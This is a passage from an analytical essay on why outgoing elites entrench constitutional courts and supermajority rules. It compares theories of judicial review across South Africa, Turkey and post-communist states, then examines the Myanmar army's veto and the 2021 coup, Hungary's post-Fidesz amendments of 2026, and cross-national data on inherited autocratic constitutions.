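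The principles protected the outgoing side better than the two-thirds rule did. The Assembly needed 327 votes to adopt a text. The ANC had 312, just 15 short, while the National Party had 99 of the 164 needed to block. If the Assembly deadlocked, voters could eventually adopt a text by 60% in a referendum, and the ANC had just won 62.7% of the vote. But even a text put to a referendum needed the Court's certificate that it complied with the principles.

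In September 1996 the Court refused to certify the Assembly's first text. Among other faults, the text gave provinces too little power and did not protect an individual employer's right to bargain with unions. The Assembly revised it, and the Court approved the new version in December.

The interim constitution also provided for a government of national unity for up to five years. A party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly was entitled to a share of the cabinet, and one with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82 and named de Klerk. A sunset clause (a provision that expires on a set date or after a set event) protected the jobs of soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white.

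Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, conclude from these arrangements that the outgoing regime largely controlled the transition. They overstate the constraint on the ANC when they write that the cabinet had to decide by consensus. The interim constitution asked ministers to work in a consensus-seeking spirit, but the ANC could outvote its partners, and the National Party left the government in mid-1996 having gained little from its seats. The idea of a sunset clause had come from Joe Slovo, a leading communist and ANC ally, who feared in 1992 that the old army and bureaucracy might wreck a new government if they had nothing to gain from it.

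South Africa's new Constitutional Court fits Hirschl's account poorly. President Nelson Mandela appointed its eleven judges, choosing six from a list prepared by a mixed commission of judges, lawyers and politicians. Arthur Chaskalson, the Court's first president, had led a law centre that fought apartheid in the courts. Albie Sachs was an ANC veteran who had lost an arm when South African agents bombed his car. The judges of the existing higher courts, nearly all white men, would have been much more sympathetic to the old elite's interests. The National Party accepted a court that its opponents would mostly choose, presumably because it preferred this to having no court to restrain them.

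### Did the property clause protect white wealth?

Hirschl says that the National Party won conclusively on property, and the interim constitution supports him, since it protected a right to acquire, hold and dispose of property. The final constitution protects owners less. Section 25 forbids arbitrary deprivation but allows the state to expropriate land in the public interest, which expressly includes land reform. Compensation must be just and equitable, and market value is only one factor, along with others such as how the owner acquired the land and how much the state had subsidized it. People who lost land under racial laws after June 1913 can claim it back or seek other redress. The 34 principles did not mention property by name, and the Court rejected complaints that the new clause was too weak.

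Albertus and Menaldo report that two decades after apartheid, inequality was higher than at its end, and black South Africans, 80% of the population, earned on average a sixth of what whites did. The journalist Richard Poplak goes further in *Why the very DNA of most modern democracies is authoritarian in nature*, arguing that the property clause kept wealth in the hands of the apartheid elite. But the persistence of white wealth does not show that the clause preserved it. In 2017 a panel chaired by Kgalema Motlanthe, a former president, found that the need to pay compensation had not been the most serious obstacle to land reform. It put more weight on corruption, capture of the programme by the well-connected, and a lack of political will.

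When Poplak wrote, parliament was considering an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation, which he welcomed. The amendment failed in December 2021, with 204 of the 267 votes it needed. The ANC, with 230 seats, and the Economic Freedom Fighters, a party to its left with 44, could have passed it together, but the Economic Freedom Fighters voted against it because they wanted the state to take custody of all land. The two-thirds rule stopped the amendment, but the parties that defended private ownership did not have enough seats to block it on their own. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary statute, under the existing clause, that permits expropriation for no compensation in some cases.

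The ANC had its own reasons for wanting rights and courts. Hirschl suggests that it accepted them in the early 1990s to reassure investors and prevent capital flight, in contrast to the socialist programme of its 1955 Freedom Charter. That was probably one reason. But the ANC had published a bill of rights in 1943, in *Africans' Claims*, and its 1988 constitutional guidelines promised one as well. Its supporters had lived under detention without trial, censorship and forced removals, and its lawyers had sometimes beaten the government in court even under apartheid.

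South Africa's final bill of rights includes rights that the outgoing elite had little reason to request, such as those to housing, health care, food, water and social security. It gives workers a right to strike but gives employers no right to lock them out. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government's housing programme was unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need.

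Both theories explain why the losing side wanted a court, but in South Africa the winning side also had to agree to one. A party sure of a large majority should have resisted, according to Ginsburg's inequality. The ANC's desire for a peaceful handover, its need for investment and its commitment to rights explain its consent better than either theory does.

### Turkey's court and constitutional amendments

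Hirschl mentions Turkey only briefly, as a country where judges defended the secular state against religious parties. The Constitutional Court banned the Welfare Party in January 1998 and its successor, the Virtue Party, in June 2001. Virtue was then the main opposition party, with 103 of the 550 seats in parliament.

Many scholars of Turkish law have adopted this reading, but Seven and Vinx reject part of it in *The hegemonic preservation thesis revisited*. They argue that the Court's claim that it may review constitutional amendments as well as ordinary laws does not fit Hirschl's model, although it appears to. In the model, an elite consensus uses judges' prestige to restrain democracy, which implies that the constitution and the courts are too strong. Seven and Vinx think Turkey's trouble is closer to the opposite, and partly blame its repeated crises on the normative weakness of its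 1982 constitution, meaning roughly that it has had too little authority over the people it was supposed to govern.

The history of amendment review gives their argument some support, because judges claimed this power themselves and used it despite two attempts by the generals and their allies to take it away. The Court began to claim the power in 1970, under the 1961 constitution. In 1971, after the armed forces had forced out the government, parliament amended the constitution to limit the Court to checking whether amendments had followed the correct procedure, but the Court continued to annul amendments on broader grounds. The 1982 constitution, written by a military government, defined the permitted check even more narrowly, as little more than whether parliament had counted the votes properly.

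The most dramatic example came in June 2008, when the Court annulled an amendment that would have let women wear headscarves at universities. In Parliament, 411 of 550 members, well over two thirds, had voted for it. The constitution forbids any change to the article that makes Turkey a secular republic, and the judges treated a conflict with that article as a procedural fault.

Seven and Vinx propose Carl Schmitt's theory as an alternative model. Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, held that the sovereign is whoever decides when there is an emergency and the ordinary rules no longer apply. In Turkey, the main question would then be who makes the final decision when the state's basic character seems to be in danger. The Constitutional Court claimed that power in 2008, as the army had in its coups.

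This criticism applies only to Hirschl's account of how the Court got one of its powers. The party bans rested on another power, which the constitution clearly gave the Court. The 2008 decision also protected the secular elite's preferences, whatever its legal basis. Hirschl may therefore be right about whose interests the judges served, even if he is wrong about how they got the disputed power. The judges did not protect the elite for long. In September 2010 voters approved amendments that enlarged the Court from 11 judges to 17, and over the following years the governing party's preferred candidates filled more of the seats.

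### Testing insurance theory with numbers

Ginsburg tested his theory on the constitutional courts of 18 post-communist countries. He measured electoral uncertainty by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs, usually in the first election after the constitution took effect. A small gap meant nobody could be sure of governing. He checked whether countries with small gaps had larger courts, longer terms for judges and easier access for citizens, which he took as signs of a stronger court.

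All three relationships went in the expected direction, but only the one with court size was statistically significant. A gap 50 percentage points wider was associated with terms about a year and a half shorter, but this difference could easily be due to chance. An index combining the three features gave the clearest result, significant at the 97% level.

This evidence is modest. Ginsburg says it is unclear whether additional judges keep improving a court's decisions, so size is an odd measure of strength. He also had to assign lifetime judges a term, and chose eleven years. By his figures, the average gap was about 21 points in the twelve countries with open access and 30 in the six without it. He counts the Czech Republic among those six, but its court has heard complaints from individuals since the 1990s. Correcting this would strengthen his case, since the averages would become about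 20 and 35.

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, a much larger study using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Their statistical model compares each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries cannot produce the result, and it also allows for countries copying one another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence for the influence of ideas, federalism or the spread of international norms.

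In *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, Aydin-Cakir doubts that seat shares measure political uncertainty well. Countries often write constitutions after a war, coup or revolution, when there may be no sitting parliament to measure. She also compares Egypt's 2012 constitution with Tunisia's 2014 constitution. The two largest parties held about 42% and 21% of the seats in Egypt, and 41% and 13% in Tunisia. Insurance theory would predict stronger guarantees for judges in Egypt, where the gap was smaller, but Tunisia's constitution met all seven of the standards she checked and Egypt's met four.

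Her explanation is that Egypt finished drafting in eight months with little public involvement, whereas Tunisia took about two years and consulted widely, which gave rival parties time to build some trust. In data on the most recent constitutions of 140 countries, adopted between 1945 and 2018, she finds that longer drafting was associated with more guarantees of judicial independence. She stresses that these are guarantees on paper. Tunisia never managed to set up the constitutional court described in its constitution.

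*Judges and Politicians*, a book chapter on the origins of judicial independence, proposes that close competition can even reduce that independence. In countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, a weak government may need obedient judges to survive, so it puts more pressure on them as its rivals gain strength. Insurance theory assumes that a government in danger of losing power will prepare for opposition, but a government that can still avoid losing may see more benefit in controlling the courts.

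None of these tests distinguishes insurance from hegemonic preservation. An elite that is losing its hold on parliament will usually also face close elections, so both theories predict a narrow gap in seats.

### Which theory fits which case

Canada fits Hirschl's theory better than Ginsburg's. The Charter's strongest protections targeted a long-term threat from Quebec, and the federal government appointed the judges who would apply them. But the Charter lets legislatures override some rights and includes no right to property, so Canada is a much milder case than Hirschl suggests. New Zealand supports neither theory and is best left out of the count. Turkey's party bans fit Hirschl's description of judges defending an old elite, but its history of judicial review of constitutional amendments does not.

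South Africa, which Hirschl calls a very telling illustration of his thesis, fits insurance theory somewhat better. The National Party was about to lose power and accepted a court that it would not control. Insurance normally covers a risk, and this defeat was close to certain, but Ginsburg, in *Courts and New Democracies*, counts acting as a guarantor for departing autocrats among the roles of courts. Poor litigants and opposition parties later used the same Court against ANC governments, so its protection extended well beyond the departing elite. In May 2024 the ANC won only 40% of the vote and lost its majority, so it now has its own reasons to value a court that can restrain the next government.

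## Supermajority rules after their authors lose: Myanmar and Hungary

A court can protect a defeated party that has hardly any seats left, but a supermajority rule protects a party only while it has enough seats to block changes. The party must keep winning those seats or hold them by some means other than election.

Myanmar's army, which wrote the country's 2008 constitution, gave itself a quarter of the seats in parliament. Hungary's Fidesz party, which wrote the 2011 constitution, reserved no seats and depended on voters for its blocking minority. Both lost elections heavily. The army kept its veto until it overthrew the elected government in 2021, while Fidesz lost its veto in a single day in April 2026. The countries differ in many other ways, above all in that Fidesz had no army.

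### One vote short

The army had ruled Myanmar for most of the years since 1962. In 2003 it announced a seven-step road map to what it called "discipline-flourishing democracy", and in 2008 it put its constitution to a referendum it stage-managed.

Myanmar's two houses of parliament have 664 members when every seat is filled. The commander-in-chief appoints 166 of them, exactly a quarter, and voters elect the other 498. An amendment needs more than 75% of all members, or 499 votes. If every elected member supports a change and the army's members oppose it, the change fails by one vote. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois 2026) gives the threshold as 75%, but if exactly 75% were enough, the elected members could amend the constitution by themselves. Unlike Chile's designated senators, Myanmar's officers needed no elected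 allies to stop an amendment.

The appointed members also made ordinary laws harder to pass. A majority of the whole parliament is 333 seats, so a party that all the appointed officers opposed needed 67% of the elected seats. The army also kept the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Another clause barred anyone with a foreign spouse or child from the presidency. This excluded Aung San Suu Kyi, leader of the National League for Democracy (NLD), whose late husband and two sons were British.

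In June 2015, parliament voted on lowering the threshold for constitutional amendments to 70%. Amendments would then have needed 465 votes, which elected members could have supplied without the army. The army's members helped defeat the proposal. The NLD won about three quarters of the elected seats that November. In January 2020, the party submitted 114 amendments to reduce the army's role, including one to cut the army's share of seats in stages. According to Fearon and Francois, the army's members used their guaranteed quarter of the seats to defeat them all.

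### A new post above the president

The army could block amendments, but it couldn't stop ordinary laws once the NLD had a majority. Ko Ni, a constitutional lawyer who advised Suu Kyi, noticed that the constitution didn't expressly prohibit a new office above the president. In 2016 the NLD created one, called State Counsellor, and gave it to her. The generals argued, with some reason, that this was unconstitutional. They had let it be known in January that a coup was possible, but they accepted the new post.

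Ko Ni also wanted parliament to authorize a referendum on a new constitution, which would have avoided the army's veto. A gunman killed him at Yangon airport in January 2017. Police arrested four men and named a former lieutenant colonel as the alleged mastermind. Many took the murder as a warning to the NLD, which never called the referendum.

### Why a paper veto may not be enough

The political scientist Fearon and the economist Francois ask why an army that can stay in power would let its opponents govern. Both sides could gain from a handover, because military rule risks a violent revolution and keeps out foreign aid and investment. But once the army has left office, its main way to pressure the new government is to threaten a coup, and coups become harder to carry out. The new government then needs to concede only enough to deter one.

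The following figures are invented, but the equations are theirs. Suppose control of the state yields one unit of income and influence a year, and each side values next year's unit at 90% of this year's. Controlling everything forever is then worth 10. Under military rule, each year brings a one-in-ten chance of a revolution that permanently ends the army's power and halves what the state yields. If *S* is the army's chance of surviving the year and *δ* is the discount factor, staying in power is worth *S*/(1 − *δS*) to the army. With both at 0.9, this is 0.9/0.19, or 4.74.

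Now suppose the army hands over all its power, and its chance of retaking power is 90% of its earlier chance of keeping it. A coup is then worth 0.9 × 4.74, or 4.26, to the army. The new government offers the army exactly that and keeps the rest. The generals foresee this, so they never hand over power, even though doing so would prevent a destructive revolution. The result is the same if leaving office lowers their chance by only 1%.

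| Arrangement | Army | Opposition | Expected loss from revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military rule continues | 4.74 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Army hands over everything | 4.26 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Army keeps direct control of 62% | 6.18 | 3.82 | 0 |

In the last row, the army puts part of the state's income under its own control before it leaves office. The new government can't take that part by passing a law. It would have to abandon the arrangement and risk a fight, an option worth 3.82 to it in this example. The army can therefore keep the remaining 6.18, and both sides do better than under military rule. The deal also depends on the army staying fairly strong. If its chance of regaining power fell below 69% of its former chance of keeping power, no division would satisfy both sides.

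The prospect of extra foreign aid and investment gives the generals a reason to hand over power only if they keep some of that power. If they give up everything, the new government will capture the gains. In Myanmar, foreign governments began to ease sanctions after the NLD won 43 of 45 seats in by-elections in 2012, and the army's business partners were well placed to profit.

Fearon and Francois conclude that veto clauses protect an old elite only if it also keeps control of armed force and revenue. Their model partly assumes this, because it gives constitutional clauses no power of their own. It can show what an elite would need if its opponents were willing to ignore the constitution, but not how often opponents are willing to do so.

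### What the army kept, and the coup

Fearon and Francois identify three sources of income and influence that the NLD could not easily take:

- The General Administration Department, which runs Myanmar day to day at township level, belonged to the army's home affairs ministry. It moved to civilian control in December 2018, at least on paper.
- Jade came mainly from the conflict areas of the north. The campaign group Global Witness valued production in 2014 at $31 billion, about half of the country's official GDP, though that may be too high. Most of it went untaxed to China.
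- Two huge conglomerates, run by the army and its friends, were the usual partners for foreign investors. Sean Turnell, Suu Kyi's economic adviser, guessed that they controlled perhaps 20% of the economy.

In November 2020 the NLD won more than 80% of the vote and did well even where many voters were soldiers. In one version of the model, both sides sometimes learn in advance that the army is about to lose its ability to stage a coup. The army then stages one immediately, because it expects to get nothing once that ability is gone. Fearon and Francois think the election may have been such a warning, because Suu Kyi would have another five years in power and her advisers were planning to reduce the army's economic power.

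On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army arrested Suu Kyi and declared a state of emergency. It alleged electoral fraud but never produced evidence, and it claimed to be using the constitution's emergency powers. Dwe Bu, a politician from Kachin state, had warned in 2016 that someone could provoke violence and give the army a legal way to take over.

The army overthrew an elected government that could not have amended the constitution without military consent. This suggests the generals were worried about matters their veto did not cover, such as control of officials, companies and their own troops. Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, also seems to have wanted to be head of state, and Fearon and Francois accept that the full story may never be known. Because they developed their model with Myanmar in mind, the case can illustrate the model but not test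 it.

The coup set off a civil war that was still going on in January 2026. The regime had just held elections in the areas it controlled, less than half of the country, and had banned opposition parties from taking part.

### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Fidesz won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in 2010. The following year it used its majority to adopt a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without the opposition's support. Amending it requires the votes of two thirds of all members of parliament, or 133 of the current 199. A cardinal law, which covers a subject listed in the constitution, requires the votes of two thirds of the members present.

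Hungary already had laws that required a two-thirds majority before 2011, but Fidesz greatly extended their scope. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) counts about 35 areas, from family policy to taxation, reserved for these "cardinal laws". Fidesz had just won a landslide and was hardly an outgoing elite, but in June 2011 its leader, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, told the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments on economic legislation.

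The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, objected the same month. It accepted special majorities for a few basic matters, such as the main rules on courts, but complained that Fidesz had applied them to ordinary policy, including family, social and tax policy, and often to the details. The Commission argued that if a newly elected majority can't change such laws, elections lose much of their meaning, and a party that once holds two thirds of the seats can keep its preferences in law long after voters have turned against it.

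Fidesz also filled senior offices for long terms. Until 2026, judges of the Constitutional Court and the head of the State Audit Office served for twelve years, or three full parliamentary terms, and the prosecutor general and the president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, served for nine. Electing a successor to any of them took 133 votes.

### How 53% of the vote became 71% of the seats

Fidesz's sixteen years in government ended on 12 April 2026, when it lost the election to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had broken with Orbán in 2024. Tisza won 53% of the vote, against 38% for Fidesz and its small ally KDNP (Gizińska, 2026, *Elections in Hungary*). In the final count, Tisza had 141 of the 199 seats (Uitz, 2026, *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*).

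The electoral law that Fidesz passed in 2011 gives the largest party several advantages. Voters fill 106 seats in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, so a party moderately ahead almost everywhere takes nearly all of them. The other 93 seats come from national party lists. Votes for losing district candidates are added to their parties' list totals as compensation, but so are the votes a winner didn't need. If a candidate wins by 30,000 votes to 20,000, her party's list receives another 9,999 votes.

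The last column below divides all 199 seats in proportion to the votes of the three parties that entered parliament.

| Party | Share of vote | Seats won | Seats in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53% | 141 | about 109 |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 38% | 52 | about 78 |
| Our Homeland (far right) | about 6% | 6 | about 12 |

Blocking a constitutional amendment in Hungary takes 67 members of parliament. Fidesz would have had enough on its own under proportional representation, but under the electoral system it had designed, Fidesz and the other opposition parties together had only 58. Fidesz had expected to keep winning and chose a rule that favoured the winner, so it lost its blocking minority when another party came first. Chile's junta, by contrast, planned for defeat and chose a rule that favoured the runner-up.

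If Fidesz had reserved a quarter of the seats for its own appointees, as Myanmar's army did, Tisza's 71% of the elected seats would have been about 53% of the chamber, enough for Magyar to govern but not to change the constitution.

### What Tisza changed

Parliament adopted the Sixteenth Amendment on 15 June. Daily Sabah's *Hungary passes amendment preventing Orban return to top office* gives the vote as 135 to 50, with six abstentions. Nobody who has been prime minister for a total of eight years since May 1990 can hold the office again, which excludes Orbán. The limit also applies to Magyar, who will reach it in 2034 if he stays in office without a break. Uitz reads the limit partly as a gesture of self-restraint.

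The amendment also abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to counter foreign influence in public life, and affected the foundations to which Fidesz had transferred universities and other public assets. One of these, the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, trained young conservatives. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law which prevents Viktor Orbán* (2026) quotes the Collegium's board chair, Balázs Orbán, formerly the prime minister's political director, condemning the foundations' nationalization. The foundations gave Fidesz's allies money outside the government's control, somewhat like the Burmese army's companies. But unlike those companies, they had no soldiers to defend them, and a two-thirds majority could rewrite the laws they depended on.

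The Seventeenth Amendment, of 13 July, went much further by ending the term of Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz-dominated parliament had elected president for five years in 2024. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that it passed by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz and KDNP boycotted the vote. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports that Sulyok signed the amendment but protested that it made the presidency subservient to the government.

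In August parliament elected András Baka to succeed him. According to Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026), Fidesz had removed Baka as chief justice in 2011, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled this unlawful. Fidesz had ended Baka's term early through provisions that accompanied its new constitution, much the same method later used to remove the president.

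The amendment also restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the Court's president. New judges serve nine years instead of twelve, and the judges again choose their own president. The heads of the Kúria and of the courts' administration now serve six years, and parliament chooses them from candidates nominated by judges. The prosecutor general still serves nine years, and the head of the State Audit Office still serves twelve.

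In July the Budget Council (Fiscal Council in the official translation) lost its power to veto the budget. Its three members are its own president, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office. The veto worried the new government, Gizińska explains, because Hungary's president may dissolve parliament if it has not adopted a budget by 31 March. Fidesz's appointees on the Council could have refused every budget, and a president chosen by Fidesz could then have called new elections.

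Finally, Tisza shortened the list of subjects that require cardinal laws. The Ministry of Justice's *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the text in force on 19 July, requires only an ordinary law for the basic rules on taxes and pensions and the detailed rules on the central bank and the State Audit Office. Gizińska also lists state assets and farmland among the subjects removed, but that text still requires cardinal laws for both. Family protection, elections, the courts and media regulation also still require them.

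Tisza had two thirds of the seats, so it could already change all these laws. The shorter list will mainly help later governments with smaller majorities, whether led by Tisza or its opponents.

### A government with 55% of the seats

Under proportional representation, Tisza would have had about 109 seats, or 55%. The second column below shows what a government with that many seats could have done under the rules Tisza inherited, and the third shows what it could do under the rules in force since July.

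| Decision | Rules before July 2026 | Rules since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elect a prime minister (100 votes) | Yes | Yes |
| Pass ordinary laws | Yes | Yes |
| Pass a budget | Only if the Budget Council agreed | Yes |
| Change basic tax and pension rules | No | Yes |
| Change laws on family protection, elections, courts or media regulation | No | No |
| Elect constitutional judges or a prosecutor general (133 votes) | No | No |
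| Amend the constitution (133 votes) | No | No |
| Elect a new president when a term ends | Yes, in a second round | Yes, in a second round |

Tisza would have needed 24 more votes to amend the constitution. Our Homeland had only 12, so at least 12 would have had to come from Fidesz. Sulyok could have stayed in office until 2029. Whenever a judge's or prosecutor's term ended, the government would have needed Fidesz's agreement on a successor. A referendum would not have helped, since the Fundamental Law forbids referendums on amending it, on taxes and on parliamentary elections.

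A weakness of the rule for cardinal laws is that it counts only the members present. A government with 109 votes can pass a cardinal law if no more than 54 other members attend, which means at least 36 of the 90 opposition members must be absent. If Fidesz had boycotted a vote on a cardinal law, as it boycotted the vote on the July amendment, the law would have passed.

Poland's experience suggests that a Hungarian government with 55% of the seats would have obeyed these rules. Fearon and Francois's reasoning suggests instead that it might have called the Fundamental Law illegitimate and ignored it, since Fidesz had no army to enforce it. In Poland, Donald Tusk's government took office in 2023 without enough seats to override presidential vetoes. Uitz describes how vetoes by Andrzej Duda, a president close to the previous government, defeated the new government's plan for restoring the rule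 of law. Tusk looked for ways around the vetoes but did not disregard them.

Hungary's president has a weaker veto. He can return a law once, and parliament can then pass it again by the same majority. But he can also refer it to the Constitutional Court, where in 2026 the judges had all won their seats under Fidesz. Defying the Court would probably have put at risk the roughly €35 billion that the European Union was withholding, largely over the rule of law. Foreign money can therefore help enforce constitutional rules even when the old elite has no troops, but only if those who control the money want the government to follow the law.

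### Objections to the new majority's methods

Critics of the July amendment include organizations that had opposed Orbán for years. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) objects that the public had only five days to comment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary bills. Human Rights Watch said that the plans to remove Sulyok and the Court's president lacked due process, in a statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* (2026).

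In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Helsinki Committee staff lawyers Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) think Sulyok had failed in his duties badly enough to justify his removal. But they object that the government removed him in one sentence among miscellaneous provisions and explained it only by a vague reference to an extraordinary authorization from voters. Gizińska reports a worry that any later two-thirds majority could end the prosecutor general's term in the same way.

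They think Tisza did too little about the Constitutional Court. An age limit removes judges regardless of how they were chosen. They would instead have removed every judge whom Fidesz chose without meaningful opposition involvement, and given today's opposition a real say in choosing replacements. Tisza can now fill the four vacancies alone, for terms that could run past the 2030 and 2034 elections.

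They consider the new term limit for members of parliament the worst provision. Anyone who has served twelve years, or won a seat in three elections, can't run again, and earlier service counts. According to Gizińska, this bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from running in the next election. Nearly all of Tisza's members are newcomers, and most will be free to run until 2038. The rule will bind Tisza too, but long after it has removed many of the party's most experienced opponents.

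The amendment also created an office to recover stolen public assets and gave it some of the protections Fidesz had used. Parliament elects the office's leaders to six-year terms by a two-thirds vote, and a cardinal law governs its details. *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, a briefing for businesses by the law firm CMS, says that only a constitutional amendment can now abolish the office or change its core mandate.

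Supporters reply that much of the package limits the government. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws in full, and judges have more influence over who leads them. These are real concessions, since Tisza had the votes to keep Fidesz's rules and benefit from them.

In November parliament barred many former officials and managers of state companies from leading larger sports organizations for four years after leaving office. Infostart's *Korlátozta a parlament a politikusok sportvezetői szerepvállalását* (2026) quotes Fidesz calling the measure revenge and promising to reverse it once Tisza has gone.

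### The plan for a new constitution

Hungary appears not to have amended the Fundamental Law again by early December 2026, when Magyar began the process of replacing it. Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* describes a bill for a council of 40 members. The governing party would choose ten, the opposition groups in parliament six, and parties outside parliament four. Civil society groups, legal bodies and academic institutions would supply the other twenty. The council would only advise, and the government would write the text.

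Magyar also wants to stop each new two-thirds majority from amending the constitution. He has a good argument, since Hungary amended the Fundamental Law seventeen times in fifteen years, usually to suit whoever was in power. But Tisza can adopt the new text with 133 votes, and a later parliament might need more than that to change it.

The government says it intends to let voters confirm the new constitution in a referendum, which Fidesz did not do in 2011. It would first have to make such a referendum legally possible. Parliament is due to vote on the drafting procedure in February 2027.

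## What cross-national data show about constitutions written by outgoing elites

Chile, Myanmar and Hungary attract scholars because their rulers entrenched so much, but these cases can't show how often outgoing elites write the rules for the democracy that follows, or how often doing so benefits them. The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo have tried to find out from lists of every transition to democracy since 1800. Their counts suggest that new democracies very often start with a dictatorship's constitution. The effects of those constitutions are harder to establish, because an elite strong enough to leave one behind is usually strong in other ways too.

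### How common it is

In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization*, an early presentation of their model, Fearon and Francois (2020) count 77 transitions to democracy between 1946 and 2004. In 37 of them (48%), the new democracy kept a constitution from the autocratic period. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) find the same share over a longer period in *Dealing with Dictators*, with 54 of 113 transitions since 1875. Their other estimates are higher, at 71% in a 2014 article for general readers and 66% (80 of 122 transitions since 1800) in their 2018 book.

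Fearon and Francois took their coding of constitutions from Albertus and Menaldo's earlier work, so the agreement on 48% does not independently confirm that figure. The rise to 66% comes mostly from reclassification. Twenty outgoing leaders listed without an autocratic constitution in the 2014 article are listed with one in the book, and none moved the other way. Spain, Poland, Romania, Kenya and Ghana are among the countries affected.

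Albertus and Menaldo call a constitution autocratic if it was both drafted and adopted in years of entirely authoritarian rule. A democracy has a democratic constitution if it writes a new one at the transition, returns to an older democratic one, or later replaces the one it inherited. They count a country as a democracy only if it elects its legislature and executive, it has more than one party, and control of the executive has passed between parties. South Africa, the book's opening example, is missing from its list of transitions, probably because the African National Congress had never lost power by the end of the period the data cover.

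"Inherited from a dictatorship" is also a much broader category than "written by an outgoing elite". The winners of a revolution wrote Mexico's constitution in 1917, and the book counts it as autocratic because it was still in force when the ruling party lost the presidency in 2000. The book also counts Romania's communist constitution, which Romania replaced in 1991, a year after the transition. According to the book's list, 26 of the 80 democracies eventually replaced the constitution they inherited, 21 of them within five years. Without these 21, the share falls from 66% to 48%. About half is therefore a reasonable estimate for constitutions that lasted, and the share that an elite designed for its own exit must be smaller.

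By Fearon and Francois's count, 25 of 42 military regimes and 9 of 17 single-party regimes passed on a constitution, but only 3 of 17 personalist regimes, in which power depended on one man, did so. They expected this difference because an army or a party can survive its leader and keep benefiting from a favourable constitution. A personal ruler who steps down may benefit very little from one.

### Redistribution from 1972 to 2008

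An influential theory holds that democracy should make incomes more equal, because most voters earn less than the average and can vote to tax the rich. The evidence for this is weak. In *Gaming Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) suggest that democracy redistributes only when the old elite was too weak to write its rules. Where the old elite did write them, economic elites may even prefer democracy to a dictator, who can seize their property whenever he likes.

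They tested this on countries around the world from 1972 to 2008. As Albertus and Menaldo explain, they used three measures of redistribution:

- public spending on education, health and housing;
- spending on welfare and social insurance, such as pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits;
- taxes on income, profits and capital gains, which fall mostly on people with higher incomes.

Albertus and Menaldo report that democracy was associated with more redistribution if the transition had followed a revolution or the country had avoided governing under the old elite's constitution, but not where elites had been strong. They found the same pattern for all three measures. In *Democracy, Elite-bias and Redistribution in Latin America*, Menaldo (2016) similarly argues that redistribution in the region is unlikely if authoritarian elites can manipulate the democratic rules.

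These measures capture budgets better than equality. In many poorer countries, social insurance mainly covers people with formal jobs, who are rarely the poorest. The measures also omit land reform, such as Peru's in the 1970s, when a military government took large estates from their owners.

This result is a correlation, and Albertus and Menaldo's own theory gives a reason to be careful with it. They argue that elites impose a constitution when they are strong on the eve of democracy. Strong elites can also keep taxes low by funding parties, owning newspapers or threatening to move their money abroad. A country with such an elite might redistribute little under any constitution, so the inherited text could reflect the elite's power and have little effect of its own. Albertus and Menaldo respond that their finding also holds with instrumental variables, a method for separating cause from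 correlation that they describe in more detail in their work on dictators.

### What happened to the dictators

*Dealing with Dictators*, by the same two authors, examines whether a constitution protects the dictator himself. For each of 113 transitions, it records whether the last autocratic leader suffered exile, imprisonment or death within a year of losing office. This happened to 5 of the 54 leaders who left a constitution behind (9%) and 14 of the 59 who did not (24%). The article reports 4% and 12% because it divides both counts by all 113 transitions.

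In Albertus and Menaldo's simplest statistical model, an autocratic constitution lowers the probability of punishment by 15 percentage points, a difference significant at the 5% level. The difference rises to 19 points when they also control for the country's wealth, civil war and the leader's record in international conflicts. It remains after they control for the type of regime. That control matters because they find that personalist rulers were more likely to be punished than military ones, and such rulers also rarely leave a constitution, so regime type could have explained the whole result.

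Strong dictators may be better able both to impose a constitution and to stay out of prison. To separate the constitution's effect from that of the dictator's strength, Albertus and Menaldo used instrumental variables, which are factors that make an inherited constitution more likely but affect a dictator's fate in no other way. They chose the age of the state, as a sign of its administrative capacity, and whether the dictatorship had a legislature with real power. Going from the least to the most established state raised the probability of an inherited constitution by 65 percentage points, and an effective legislature raised it by 21. Dictators for whom these factors made an inherited constitution more likely were also punished less.

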